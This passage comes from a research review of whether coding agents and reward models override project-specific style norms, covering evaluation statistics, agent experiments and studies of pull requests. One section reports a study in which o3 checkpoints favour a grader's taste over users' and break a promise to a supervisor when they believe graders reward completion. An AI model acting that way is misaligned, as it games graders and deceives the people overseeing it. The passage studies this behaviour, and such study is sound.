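If the model with 97% and 12% is tested on 20 pairs in each of 100 projects, treating the 2,000 pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.9 percentage points and a 95% interval of 78% to 82%. Clustering by project gives a standard error of 3.4 points and an interval of 73% to 87%. Doubling the number of projects would reduce the clustered standard error to 2.4 points, while doubling the number of functions per project would hardly change it.

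Real evaluations show effects of similar size. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Evan Miller found a clustered standard error about three times the naive one. He recommends reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) found that clustering tasks by repository changes which models are in the leading group on some versions of SWE-bench.

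The same formula works for comparing two runs, such as one reward model with and without context. The team replaces s_i with the difference between the two results on pair i. Since both runs use the same pairs, the difficulty of each pair largely cancels out.

There will probably be few minority projects, and the usual confidence intervals are too narrow when there are few clusters (here, projects). In a simulation for *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for data analysis agents, a common resampling method produced "95%" intervals that contained the true value 91% of the time with 12 clusters and 92% with 15. Intervals based on the t distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of clusters, contained it 93% to 95% of the time. For 20 projects, this means multiplying the standard error by 2.09 instead of 1.96. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also warns against standard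 intervals for small samples, and gets better results from a Bayesian model that includes the clusters. Teams that prefer resampling can use *evalci* (2026), a Python library that resamples whole clusters.

Projects that share a style guide may need to count as one cluster. Google's ban on C++ exceptions covers many of its repositories, so a team that tested ten of them would learn about only one decision.

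### What happens when only the context changes

Nobody appears to have published a paired test on code with real project norms. The closest precedent, *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), uses general chatbot answers. Its data set presents the same two answers in two contexts, and the better answer in one context is the worse answer in the other. For example, a student asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. An essay about vitamins is better for a nutrition class, and one about restaurant sales is better for a business competition.

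A model that ignores context can get only half of these pairs right. With the context removed, all nine models scored between 49% and 53%. The eight models without special training scored between 68% and 93% when the context stated the criterion, and between 63% and 81% when it only described the situation. Each of the eight did worse with the description. If code reward models behave similarly, they will follow a rule in the contributor guide more reliably than a norm they have to infer from surrounding code. Pitis and colleagues had trained the ninth model on pairs of this kind, and it scored 98.5% with the stated criterion and 96.2% with the description. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the data, and the researchers concede that the right answer is rather easy to see with the context.

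The same study shows why an ordinary test set can't replace the paired test. Stating the criterion raised a Mistral-based reward model's score by 36 points on the reversal pairs, but by 2 points on Preference Bench, where the better answer is usually clear without the context.

Some models also kept giving their usual ratings when the context plainly contradicted them. The researchers told the models to rate poor answers higher, so a model that followed the instruction should have disagreed with people's recorded choices most of the time. UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, agreed with those choices 77.1% of the time without the instruction and 71.9% with it.

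### The context ablation in CodeFuse-CR-Bench

The nearest result from software engineering comes from *CodeFuse-CR-Bench*, where removing the context hardly changed a reward model's accuracy. The model takes a proposed code change and a review of it, and estimates whether the review, not the change, is good. Reviews were labeled good for training if developers then resolved the comment and changed the lines it referred to. The researchers collected 174,661 positive examples and 114,458 negative ones, trained the model on 90% of them, and tested it on the rest.

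| Input | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the reviewed file | 75.03% | 79.40% | 81.92% |
| Without it | 74.30% | 80.02% | 79.30% |

For comparison, always answering "good" would be right about 60% of the time on data with this balance. "Context" here means the full text of one file, without a contributor guide, other files or earlier reviews, so the model's input could not have included many norms.

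The 0.73-point difference could come from a large improvement on a few reviews or a tiny one on every kind of review. For example, if a local norm decides one review in a hundred, and the file raised accuracy on those reviews from 12% to 85% without changing it elsewhere, the overall gain would be 0.73 points. Only results per project could distinguish these cases, so the overall difference doesn't show that the model ignores context.

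The difference is also fairly small compared with the noise. With about 28,900 test examples, each accuracy has a naive standard error of 0.25 points, and accounting for clustering by repository would probably increase it.

### Can a language model judge style?

A team short of maintainers may want to have a language model judge which version is better, then check the reward model against those judgments. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence on how well that would work. Its dataset contains 2,944 pairs of Python solutions that differ in commenting, modularity, computational complexity or readability. For commenting and modularity, the researchers had a language model rewrite existing code towards the opposite style and checked the results by hand. The other pairs came from public collections of human-written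 solutions.

Seventy-three experts rated the pairs on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer A) to 5 (strongly prefer B), with no neutral option. Three experts rated each pair, and their ratings differed from one another by 1.74 points on average. The average difference was 1.49 for readability and 1.93 for commenting. Ratings chosen uniformly at random would have differed by 1.94 on average.

The experts' agreement on commenting was thus about what chance would produce, but their preferences were not necessarily arbitrary. They saw a task and two snippets but no project, and answered from their own working experience. In a separate survey of 25 software engineers, respondents said that all four qualities depend on company or project requirements. The experts may well have been applying the norms of different workplaces. If so, averaging their ratings would create the same problem as pooling reviews.

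Mokhova and colleagues gave 13 language models a simpler choice between A and B, then swapped the order. In the basic setup, the share of cases in which a model chose the same solution both times ranged from 0% for Qwen3-8B to 63% for GPT-5 mini. Choosing at random would give 50%. Qwen3-8B scored 0% because it always chose the same letter.

The models also had to choose between descriptions of the two styles, such as "minimal commenting" and "extensive commenting". GPT-5 mini's choice of description matched its choice of code only 25% of the time. Asking a judge which style it prefers is therefore a poor way to predict which code it will reward.

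Five of the 13 models then rated the pairs on the experts' scale. All except GPT-5 mini almost always chose the ends of the scale, whereas the experts used all of it. GPT-5 mini's ratings had roughly the same distribution as the experts' but were often wrong on individual pairs, missing the experts' average by 1.85 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked the pairs most like the experts did, with a rank correlation of 0.45.

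Polarised ratings are a particular problem for measuring a context effect. A judge that gives only ratings of 0 or 5 can register a complete reversal but not a partial one, so it would show no change between the two projects in the worked example, where the gap moved from 1.4 to 1.2.

Some apparent errors by the judges may be faults in the pairs. In one pair, the task was to choose the most valuable items that fit a weight limit and return both the items and their total value. Asked to weigh computing costs, GPT-5 mini chose the much slower program. Its explanation was that the faster one returned the value but not the items. If so, the two programs did not do the same job, a difference that the shared tests in step 3 should catch.

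Judges do little better at matching choices that developers made while working. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges, two of them reward models, on code completion, code editing and chat. Even after they discarded verdicts that changed with the order of the options, the best judge was only 6 to 18 points above chance, depending on the setting. The reward models had no order bias, but one was close to chance in all three settings and the other was clearly better than chance only on completions. Judges gave too little weight to clarity in completions, and Mittal and colleagues suggest that clarity may depend on things like team conventions, which aren't evident from the code shown to the judge.

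On 30 of the editing examples, human annotators matched the developer's choice only 67% of the time, so outside programmers are not a dependable reference either. Labels for a paired-style test should come from the project's written norms and recent reviews, or from its maintainers where those are unclear.

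## Testing whether coding agents override local norms

A reward model that fails the paired-style test may still do little harm. Its penalty on a minority norm might be tiny compared with the reward for passing tests, or beta might be large enough to keep the agent close to its original behavior. To find out, a team has to run the agent in projects with known norms and examine its code. If the agent breaks a norm, the team also has to determine whether the agent had seen that norm.

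### Did the agent see the norm?

Suppose an agent adds a fallback in one of the 20 projects that want the program to stop. This is an override if the norm had reached the agent and an omission if it hadn't. Most agents keep a log of the files they open, so a tester can often tell which it was. Let v be the share of runs in which the norm reached the agent. Then

$$\text{breach rate} = v\,b_{\text{seen}} + (1-v)\,b_{\text{unseen}}$$

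where b is the share of runs that break the norm, among those in which the agent had or hadn't seen it. Overrides make up the part with b_seen, and omissions make up the rest. If an agent breaks a norm in 40% of runs, but saw it in only 10% of runs and broke it in a fifth of those, then overrides account for 2 of the 40 points.

Agents may often miss a project's written rules. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) started from 455 rules that 102 open-source communities had published about AI-generated contributions. Agents received an issue to fix and a copy of the repository that included the rules. They opened the files containing the rules in only 3.5% of runs, not counting AGENTS.md, which loads automatically. Compliance was low and uneven. An agent can override a rule only if it has read it, so if a rule appears only in a file that agents open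 in 3.5% of runs, overrides can account for at most 3.5 percentage points of its breach rate. These rules concern AI contributions, not code style, but an agent that doesn't open the contributor guide will also miss the style rules in it.

A norm can also be in the agent's context without influencing what it does. The clearest evidence of an override is a transcript in which the agent mentions the norm and then departs from it, but agents don't write down everything that affects their choices. The tester can therefore repeat the task with the norm in an instruction file that always loads. Breaches that disappear were probably omissions, and those that remain are overrides. This test undercounts overrides of norms that appear only in code, because writing a norm down also emphasizes it.

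### Agents usually follow the code next to their change

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, ran the most direct test so far. They built a small task-tracking web application in Python with six endpoints, the addresses where a web program answers requests. Three handled tasks and three handled projects, each in its own file. Agents had to add another endpoint to look up a single task. The researchers studied six style choices that this job leaves open, one at a time, with hidden tests that accept either option.

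The four agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, running in Codex. Each agent attempted each version of the task 15 times, starting from a fresh copy of the repository. Including later trials in open-source projects, there were 5,625 trials.

To find the agents' defaults, the researchers first deleted all six endpoints. The agents had the same default for every choice, and only one of 360 runs departed from it. The defaults were the most direct way to write the code, such as returning a number as a number. The researchers then restored the six files, rewritten in the opposite style, and the agents followed them in 359 of 360 runs. For example, the agents had used a dictionary to look up priority labels in 59 of 60 runs, but never did when the existing files used a chain of `if` statements.

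The researchers also tested the agents on a repository with conflicting styles. When the three task files used one style and the three project files used the other, the agents followed the task files in 96% of runs and the project files in 4%.

Those two percentages use labels that the researchers had fixed before they knew the agents' defaults. Grouping the published counts by default gives a more direct measure of override:

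| Choice | Agents' default | Opposite style | Followed the task files when all six files opposed the default | Followed them when only the three task files did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Number | Text | 60/60 | 60/60 |
| Field names | `project_id` | `projectId` | 60/60 | 60/60 |
| Responses | Bare object | Object wrapped in `data` | 60/60 | 47/60 |
| True/false names | `completed` | `is_completed` | 59/60 | 60/60 |
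| Missing records | Endpoint builds the "not found" response | Shared code builds it | 60/60 | 60/60 |
| Priority labels | Dictionary | Chain of `if` statements | 60/60 | 53/60 |
| Total | | | 359/360 | 340/360 |

In the last column, the agents departed from the task files in 20 of 360 runs. When the task files matched the default and the project files opposed it, the agents departed from the task files in only 6. Defaults therefore seem to influence the agents, but weakly and unevenly. Of the 20 departures, 13 were on wrapped responses, all by the two Claude models, and 7 were on priority labels, all by Sonnet and GPT-6 Sol. In each of these runs, three project files also followed the convention the agent chose, so it was choosing between two local precedents.

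Zhu and colleagues then tested two of the choices in four open-source projects written in Python, Go and TypeScript. On error handling, all 945 working solutions that they could classify followed the nearby code. On whether to wrap responses, 355 of 417 did. Agents left out the wrapper in 62 of the 210 runs where the existing code used one, but never added one where the existing code returned bare objects. Sonnet accounted for 51 of the 62, including all 30 of its runs in one Go project, where GPT-6 Sol used the wrapper every time.

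Sonnet wrote the wrapper in that project in all 15 runs where an instruction file specified it, so it was able to do so. This part of the study looks most like override. A reward for the majority convention could produce this one-sided pattern, but so could a general preference for shorter code or the frequency of bare objects in the text the model was first trained on. The researchers controlled which examples were available but not which ones the agent noticed, so some of the 62 may have been omissions.

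### How far does this result reach?

Together, these trials are the strongest evidence against a general tendency to override local norms. In the earlier calculation with a beta of 0.25, an agent followed a visible minority norm only 3% of the time. Only Sonnet's result in the Go project was similar, since it never used the wrapper without an instruction. Either the developers don't use a strong pooled style reward, or their training doesn't affect most of these choices, or the agents have mostly learned to put local precedent first.

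In the controlled trials on local precedent, however, the task told agents to follow the conventions of the existing code, without naming the choice under study. Many contributor guides contain a similar instruction, but users often leave it out. An agent with a strong trained preference might match the surrounding code when reminded and fall back on its default otherwise. The tasks in the open-source projects gave no guidance about the choice itself, although they may have kept the general reminder. Running the same trials with and without that reminder would be an easy way to find out whether it changes what agents do.

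The six choices also leave out the disagreement over whether code should fall back or stop when an error occurs. In the pair on missing records, the versions differ in which part of the program reports the problem, but the user gets an error in both. A preference for catching errors may be harder to shift than a preference about field names, since a model could have learned to treat catching errors as a safety issue.

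The 360 runs are repeats of 24 combinations of agent and choice, all in one small application. They show how reliably these agents behave on this task, but are much weaker evidence of how the agents would behave on others. One failure in 360 independent runs would rule out a true failure rate above about 1.5%, but these runs are too closely related to support that bound across tasks.

The position of an example can matter more than the number of examples. Sonnet used the `projectId` style in 11 of 15 runs when it appeared only in the file that lists tasks, but never when it appeared in both of the other task files. For GPT-6 Sol, moving two examples of text identifiers between files changed the result from 0 to 15 out of 15, though Opus showed no detectable effect of this kind. Perhaps an agent picks one file as a template, but the researchers didn't establish the reason. A tester who finds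 a breach should therefore check whether the agent copied an outlier before calling it an override.

Agents can also notice a conflict and still follow the nearest code. In 45 of Sonnet's runs on identifiers, at least one project file used text identifiers. The project files were in the agent's context every time, and in 22 transcripts the agent discussed the conflicting formats, yet it followed the task files. This fits Google's practice of starting with the file and working outwards, but it breaks a project norm if the maintainers regard text identifiers as the norm for the whole project. The tester therefore has to decide which norm governs the change before scoring the runs.

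The study doesn't show what agents do in new parts of a project, where the only examples are further away, because every trial with project files also included task files. Agents might follow those examples or use their defaults. This gap is worrying because the code they write would become the local precedent for whoever works there next.

### A written rule against both the code and the default

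The researchers also tested whether an instruction could change the agents' behaviour. For identifiers, all six files used numbers, which was also the agents' default, and the instruction asked for text. Without an instruction, agents never wrote text identifiers. Across the two choices tested this way, a written rule that explicitly took precedence over existing code succeeded in 59 of 60 runs. A code example without the rule succeeded in 38 of 60, and Sonnet did not follow the example of text identifiers in any of its 15 runs.

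In the open-source projects, adding a rule to CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md raised the number of successful runs from 0 to 117 out of 120. A run succeeded if the agent wrapped the response, contrary to both the existing code and the default, and the code passed the tests. Of the three failures, two left the response bare and one wrapped it but failed a test.

So these agents almost always obeyed a clear rule that was already in their context. The study doesn't show whether they would have found the same rule in a contributor guide, or how they would have treated a milder one. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* also scores compliance separately from function, across a wider range of norms.

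### What if the agent believes a grader wants something else?

In the earlier section's algebra, training makes a fallback more likely without the agent needing to know why. An agent might also override a local norm deliberately, understanding what the user wants but writing something else because it expects a grader to reward it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research (an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour), measures this behaviour, which it calls reward-seeking.

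The researchers make two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, graders prefer double quotes around text and users prefer single quotes. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then do the same coding tasks. Write R for the share of programs that mostly use double quotes. The measure is

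$$\Delta = \text{logit}\,R(\text{grader: double, users: single}) - \text{logit}\,R(\text{grader: single, users: double})$$

where logit p = ln(p/(1−p)). A positive value means that the model leans towards the grader, and a negative value means that it leans towards users. If the two rates were 70% and 30%, Δ would be 1.69.

The documents have to describe two parties with opposing preferences because models otherwise assume that everyone agrees. In an early trial, the researchers used a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After it learned from the documents that EU law favoured a certain style, it reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, so it adopted the style. Stating a grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well either, since a capable model may recognise the test.

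The study covered quote style, defensive versus offensive error handling, and explicit loops versus comprehensions (a shorthand for building lists) in Python. It compared graders with users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints (copies saved during training) of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, and averaged the results over 14 coding evaluations.

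The lean towards graders grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints in all three comparisons that involved a grader, each with an estimated probability of growth of 1.000 to three decimal places. Comparisons between the other parties changed much less, so the later checkpoints hadn't simply become more responsive to anything in the documents. The increase was clear on short Python tasks. It was smaller on the programming exercises that the model solved as an agent, which are closer to repository work, and its direction there was uncertain in some comparisons.

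The researchers also made honesty conflict with completing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish. The early checkpoint broke the promise in 40% of runs when it believed that graders reward completion, and in 24% when it believed they reward honesty. For the late checkpoint, the rates were 87% and 9%. Believing that graders reward completion rather than honesty multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one.

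These results show that reinforcement learning can produce a model that puts a grader's taste above a user's, even on something as trivial as quotation marks, but not that any released agent puts a grader's taste above a project's norms. The checkpoints come from a single training run that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. The implanted beliefs were false, and training on invented documents may have changed the models in other ways too. "Users" meant developers around the world, and no contributor guide or existing code set the opposite norm. Most of the tasks were short, and the researchers found that models don't always recall implanted beliefs in more complex settings.

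The study is therefore compatible with what Zhu and colleagues found. The agents in Zhu and colleagues' work were given examples but no particular information about a grader, whereas the o3 checkpoints had a belief about the grader that no local norm opposed. An experiment could combine these conditions by training an agent on documents in which graders reward fallbacks, then giving it work in a project where the code in every file stops at an error.

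### What real pull requests can tell us

Experiments in small repositories leave out maintainers and much else. Several studies have examined what happens to agents' code in real projects, and some of their figures look like signs that agents override local norms.

Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, examined 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code between February and April 2025. Projects merged 475 of them, including 214 that authors or reviewers had revised first. Style changes appeared in 50 of the 214 revised pull requests (23.4%), or about one in ten of all merged pull requests.

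Not all of those 50 concern local norms, since the category includes unused imports and other things that nearly any project would want to fix. More seriously, the researchers classified the revisions only for agents' pull requests, so there is no human rate to compare with 23.4%. Revisions of any kind were about equally common, at 45.1% for agents and 41.5% for humans, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. We also can't tell from a style revision whether the agent had seen the norm. Claude Code helped write later changes in 41.1% of the revised pull requests, so in some cases the agent may have been correcting itself.

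Two of the revisions closely resemble the example of the 100 projects. In one, a developer changed the agent's code so that a failed file operation stopped the program instead of only logging a warning. In the other, a developer made sure that fatal errors in parallel work surfaced immediately. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that agents often handle errors too optimistically. But both revisions come from the same project, and the researchers counted them as bug fixes, so they may show a mistake that developers on every project would correct rather than a conflict between norms.

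### Reasons for rejection

If agents often broke local norms, we might expect maintainers to mention it when they reject a pull request. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) and *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examine hundreds of pull requests from AIDev to find out why they were rejected. Watanabe and colleagues did the same for the 92 rejections in their own data.

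| Study | Rejected pull requests | Clear fault in the agent's work | No visible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watanabe and colleagues | 92 | 4% | 64% |
| Peralta and colleagues | 353 | 36% | 33% |
| Ehsani and colleagues | 600 | 24% | 38% |

The studies use different categories and samples. For example, Peralta and colleagues left out pull requests without any human comment, while Ehsani and colleagues' 38% consists of pull requests that no person had meaningfully engaged with. Many of the remaining rejections were unrelated to code. Ehsani and colleagues found that 142 of the 600 duplicated other work.

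None of the three studies has a category for broken local norms, so breaches could appear almost anywhere in their data. If a linter enforces the norm, the breach may be recorded as a failed automatic check, a category that contains 99 of Ehsani and colleagues' 600 cases. If a reviewer enforces it, the reviewer may close the pull request without comment, which Peralta and colleagues observed. Often the reviewer fixes the problem and merges. In Peralta and colleagues' sample of merged pull requests, 15.4% showed visible involvement by reviewers, who commonly dealt with missing tests, the setup of automatic checks, or the repository's own conventions.

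The rejections closest to override are the 9 out of 600 in which the agent repeatedly misunderstood or failed to follow a reviewer's explicit instructions, since the agent had at least received them. But those instructions may not have concerned project norms, and the count includes only cases that left clear evidence, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents override norms. Even a perfect list of reasons for rejection wouldn't identify the cause, because a weak model and a model trained with a badly chosen reward can both ignore a reviewer.

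METR's blind review avoids silent rejections because the maintainers had to give a reason whenever they asked for changes. Of the 296 agent-written pull requests they reviewed, 265 had passed the tests. The share that failed on code quality is still a poor measure of broken norms. That category also covers wordy code, and each rejection counts only under its main reason, so a change with both a bug and a broken norm would normally count as a bug. The maintainers also worked without the linters that would usually have caught some breaches before review.

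METR found that GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models on the same tasks. This suggests that something about a model or its training affects how acceptable its code is. But GPT-5 and Anthropic's models differ in their training data, size and instructions as well as their rewards, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a reward model.

### Differences within the same repository

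Comparing agents with people in the same project controls for differences in norms between projects. Hora and Robbes (2026) made this comparison for mocks in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*. Mocks replace real components, such as a database, in tests. They make a test fast and predictable, but the test can pass even when the real component would fail.

The researchers examined 1.25 million commits from 2025. In 179 repositories with at least 50 commits by agents, the median share of test commits that added mocks was 36% for agents and 28% for everyone else. In 282 repositories with less agent activity, the medians were 27% and 24%. Both differences were statistically significant, but the researchers rated the effect as small in the first group (Cliff's delta of 0.25) and negligible in the second (0.002). Cliff's delta is the chance that a randomly chosen agent share exceeds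 a randomly chosen non-agent share, minus the chance of the reverse.

The busier repositories may therefore contain a real difference in testing style, but that doesn't show that agents broke a norm. A project may have no norm about mocks. Developers may also give agents different work from their own, such as adding tests to old code that is hard to test without mocks. Even if the agents' training is responsible, a pooled style reward is an unlikely cause. Hora and Robbes suggest that tests with mocks may be easier to generate automatically. If so, a reward for passing tests would favour them whatever reviewers thought.

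The human comparison group may also include some agent work, because researchers usually identify agents by traces such as a co-author line in a commit, and not every agent leaves one. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) therefore describes its human pull requests as primarily the work of humans. If unmarked agents wrote a fifth of the "human" commits and behaved like the marked ones, an observed difference of 8 points between the groups would correspond to a real one of about 10.

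Agents may also do worse than people because they see less of the project. Farrag tested a version of this idea, reasoning that if agents have a limited view, the share of review comments that point to existing code elsewhere should rise with repository size, and rise faster for agents than for humans. The data supported this only weakly, and the support depended on the details of the analysis. The share also rose for human pull requests, which shows that large repositories cause trouble for people as well as agents. More than half of the comments on agents' work were on pull requests that a developer had opened from a personal account, and that developer may have told the agent about code it hadn't seen. Farrag's result therefore doesn't rule out a limited view as an explanation.

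### Error handling in code that passes the same tests

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) provide the most relevant field evidence for the running example in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*. They took real issues from four coding benchmarks, removed the bodies of the functions that a solution would have to change, and had an agent write new ones. They kept only the versions that matched the original behaviour on the tests. An agent then tried to solve each original issue twice, once starting from the agent-written code and once from the human code.

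Agents solved fewer issues when building on agent-written code than on human-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and the largest drop was 13.1 percentage points. In 454 cases the agent succeeded from only one of the two starting points, and in 64.3% of those cases it was the human-written code.

The usual measures of code complexity explained little of this, and differences in input checks and error handling explained it better. When the agent's version differed from the human version in its checks or error handling, the odds that only the human starting point led to success were 1.83 times as high (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92). Some agents had added a check that raised an error. Others had supplied an empty default where the human code would have failed, much like a fallback in one of the 20 projects.

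This result is weak evidence of a trained preference for fallbacks, because the researchers combined extra checks, silent fallbacks and other changes to error handling into one category. A pooled reward for fallbacks should push code in one direction, and the odds ratio doesn't show whether that happened. The agents also had to rewrite functions whose bodies had been removed. This may have removed the best evidence of how the project handled errors there, in which case many of the differences would be omissions.

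The human version also had some advantage in the later tests, because they were written for a project that contained it. Even so, when a language model examined the failures, it attributed only 20.6% of them to the difference in error handling. The result is a good reason to include error handling in a test of coding agents, but it provides only weak evidence about its cause.

### An experiment that could identify the cause

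None of these studies varied the reward, so none of them can show what a reward model did. A direct experiment would train the same policy in three ways, preferably starting from a model that has had no earlier reinforcement learning on code:

1. With a reward for passing tests and no style reward.
2. With the same test reward plus a style score from a pooled reward model that sees only the code.
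3. With the same test reward plus a style score from a project-aware reward model, which learned from the same preference pairs but also sees the repository context.

The tasks, the amount of training and beta should be identical for both agents. The two style scores should also vary by the same amount between attempts at the same task, because otherwise one agent would get stronger training on style.

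The team would then give all three agents work in new projects, matched in twos as in the paired-style test, with some following the majority convention and others the minority norm. Half of the tasks should include the reminder to follow existing conventions. To separate override from omission, the team would also vary where the norm appears:

| Where the norm appears | What a breach means |
|---|---|
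| In an instruction file that always loads | Override |
| In the file that the agent edits | Override, if the log shows that the agent read that part |
| Only in a contributor guide | Omission if the agent never opened the guide, otherwise override |
| Nowhere | Neither, but it reveals the agent's default |

Write N for the log-odds that an agent follows the norm in minority projects, and M for the same in majority projects. The effect of the pooled reward is

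$$E = (N_{\text{pooled}} - N_{\text{tests}}) - (M_{\text{pooled}} - M_{\text{tests}})$$

If style training only makes an agent better or worse at following local code, N and M change by the same amount and E is zero. If it makes the agent favour the majority convention, N falls, M rises and E is negative. Suppose an agent without a style reward follows the local norm 90% of the time in all projects, and the agent with the pooled reward follows it 69% of the time in minority projects and 97% in majority ones. Then E is about −2.7.

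Comparing the project-aware agent with the pooled agent shows whether missing context causes the overrides. If E is near zero for the project-aware agent but clearly negative for the pooled agent, scoring code without its context caused the overrides. If E is negative for both, the project-aware reward model probably hasn't learned to use its context, which the paired-style test can confirm. If all three agents break minority norms equally often, the cause must be the starting model or the test reward, and changing the style reward won't stop the overrides.

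The team needs several training runs of each kind, because reinforcement learning can produce different models from the same settings. It also needs enough minority projects. Suppose the change in compliance varies between projects with a standard deviation of 25 points. With 20 minority projects, the standard error from that variation is 5.6 points, so a fall of 21 points would be clearly larger than the noise, but a fall of 5 would not. Detecting a fall of 5 points with the usual 80% chance of success would take nearly 200 projects.

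Researchers could also train the pooled agent with half and with double the weight on style. If overrides become more frequent as the weight increases, they are less likely to be an accident of training. The method of opposed beliefs could then show whether the overrides come from habit or from reward seeking. An agent that writes fallbacks even when it believes graders dislike them has picked up a habit, whereas one that changes its style with the belief is seeking reward.

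An outside group could do all this with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and train. A clear result would show that pooled style rewards can cause overrides and how strong the rewards must be. It wouldn't show whether they caused overrides in a particular commercial agent, but the agent's developer could check by repeating the last stage of training without the style reward and comparing the two agents.

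## Measuring whether projects converge on one style

A tester can find overrides by looking at one project at a time, but measuring homogenization means comparing many projects with one another.

### One norm in 100 projects

Take the share of error-handling code in each project that stops the program. If a fraction w of the projects has the minority norm, and the shares are p₁ in those projects and p₂ in the rest, the variance between projects is

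$$V = w(1-w)(p_1-p_2)^2$$

With 20 minority projects out of 100, w(1 − w) is 0.16. Suppose agents write all the code, at the rates calculated earlier for a beta of 0.5:

| Who writes the code | Stops in the 20 projects | Stops in the 80 projects | Average | Variance between projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who always follow the norm | 100% | 0% | 20% | 0.160 |
| Agent before training | 90% | 10% | 26% | 0.102 |
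| Agent after training | 36% | 0.7% | 8% | 0.020 |

Training removes about four-fifths of the remaining variance. But a fall in variance doesn't prove that an agent favours the majority convention, because random mistakes also lower it. Before training, the agent broke the norm 10% of the time in every project, which had already lowered the variance from 0.160 to 0.102. An analyst should also report the average, which random mistakes move towards 50% and a preference for the majority convention moves towards zero.

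The same training makes the 20 projects less consistent internally. Two pieces of error-handling code picked at random from one project differ in style 18% of the time before training and 46% of the time after. A study that measured variety only within projects could therefore find an increase even as the projects became more alike.

Small samples also inflate the measured variance. If each project has only three pieces of error-handling code, chance adds about 0.03 to the variance of 0.102. With 30 pieces, it adds 0.003. The measured variance can therefore fall as projects grow, even if nobody changes style. Taking the same number of examples from every project avoids this.

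To cover more than one norm, an analyst can describe each project by a list of style features, put the features on a common scale, and average the distance between all pairs of projects:

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{r<s}\lVert z_r - z_s\rVert$$

Here z_r is the list of features for project r, and n is the number of projects. With error handling as the only feature, D falls by 56% in the example, from 0.26 to 0.11. The variance falls by 81% because it squares the gaps. Percentages from studies that use different measures are therefore not comparable.

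### Naming styles on GitHub

*Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* applies the distance measure to about 1.1 million public repositories created between 2015 and September 2025 in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Java, Go and Rust. The researchers calculated nine features each for the names of functions, parameters and variables, for a total of 27. Two of the nine are the average length in characters and in words. The other seven are the shares of names that have one word, have one character, have two characters, use `snake_case`, use `camelCase`, are all capitals, or contain a digit.

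They then compared repositories in the same language that were created in the same quarter. For Python, the average distance fell from 1.389 in early 2023 to 1.115 in the third quarter of 2025, a drop of 19.7%. If all the distances shrank in proportion, the variance fell by about 36%. In the other five languages, the newest repositories were also more alike than those created just before them, though Rust changed less. TypeScript repositories had grown more diverse for years before the trend sharply reversed. JavaScript repositories had converged once before, then diverged in the early 2020s.

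To look for a link with AI, the researchers took repositories created in September 2025 and searched their commit messages for the names of five AI tools. In all six languages, repositories with a match had longer names on average. Python function names, for example, averaged 16.0 characters with a match and 13.7 without. Repositories with a match also made more use of the case pattern that was already common in their language:

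| Language | Common pattern for function names | Share with AI-related commits | Share without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | `snake_case` | 80.2% | 73.2% |
| Rust | `snake_case` | 77.9% | 66.0% |
| JavaScript | `camelCase` | 84.0% | 81.0% |
| TypeScript | `camelCase` | 74.4% | 60.9% |
| Go | `camelCase` | 93.8% | 88.6% |
| Java | `camelCase` | 85.6% | 77.8% |

A reward model that had learned each language's majority convention could produce this pattern, but so could a model that had just read a lot of code. The comparison is also imprecise, since a commit message can mention an AI tool that wrote none of the code. Only 4.0% of the eligible Python repositories had a match, so the other group, like the human group in the study of mocks, probably contains unmarked AI-written code.

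Local styles persisted despite the overall convergence. The researchers built a network of about 9 million GitHub users, linking two people if both had contributed code to the same repository. In every language except Rust, repositories generally had more similar names when their owners were direct collaborators than when they were two steps apart, and more similar names at two steps than at three. This was still true of the newest repositories. But collaborators may share code or work on similar problems, so the result doesn't show that they pass styles on to each other.

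Most of these repositories were short-lived. About 69% of those created before 2025 had no commits in their latest code dated more than 30 days after creation. The study is therefore better evidence about new and short-lived projects than about established ones with maintainers and settled norms.

### Names in research code

*code_transformed* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 22,074 GitHub repositories linked to arXiv papers from early 2020 to the third quarter of 2025. The repositories contain 1,032,016 Python and C/C++ files. The share of Python function names in `snake_case` rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. To keep large projects from dominating, the researchers averaged within each repository before averaging across repositories.

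They also had six language models solve programming-contest problems. Compared with the human contestants, the models tended to use `snake_case` more and write longer function names, which matches the trend in the Python repositories. The match was weaker for C/C++, where `snake_case` became more common but variable names got shorter on average, while every model tended to write longer ones. Some of the trends also began before language models were widely used.

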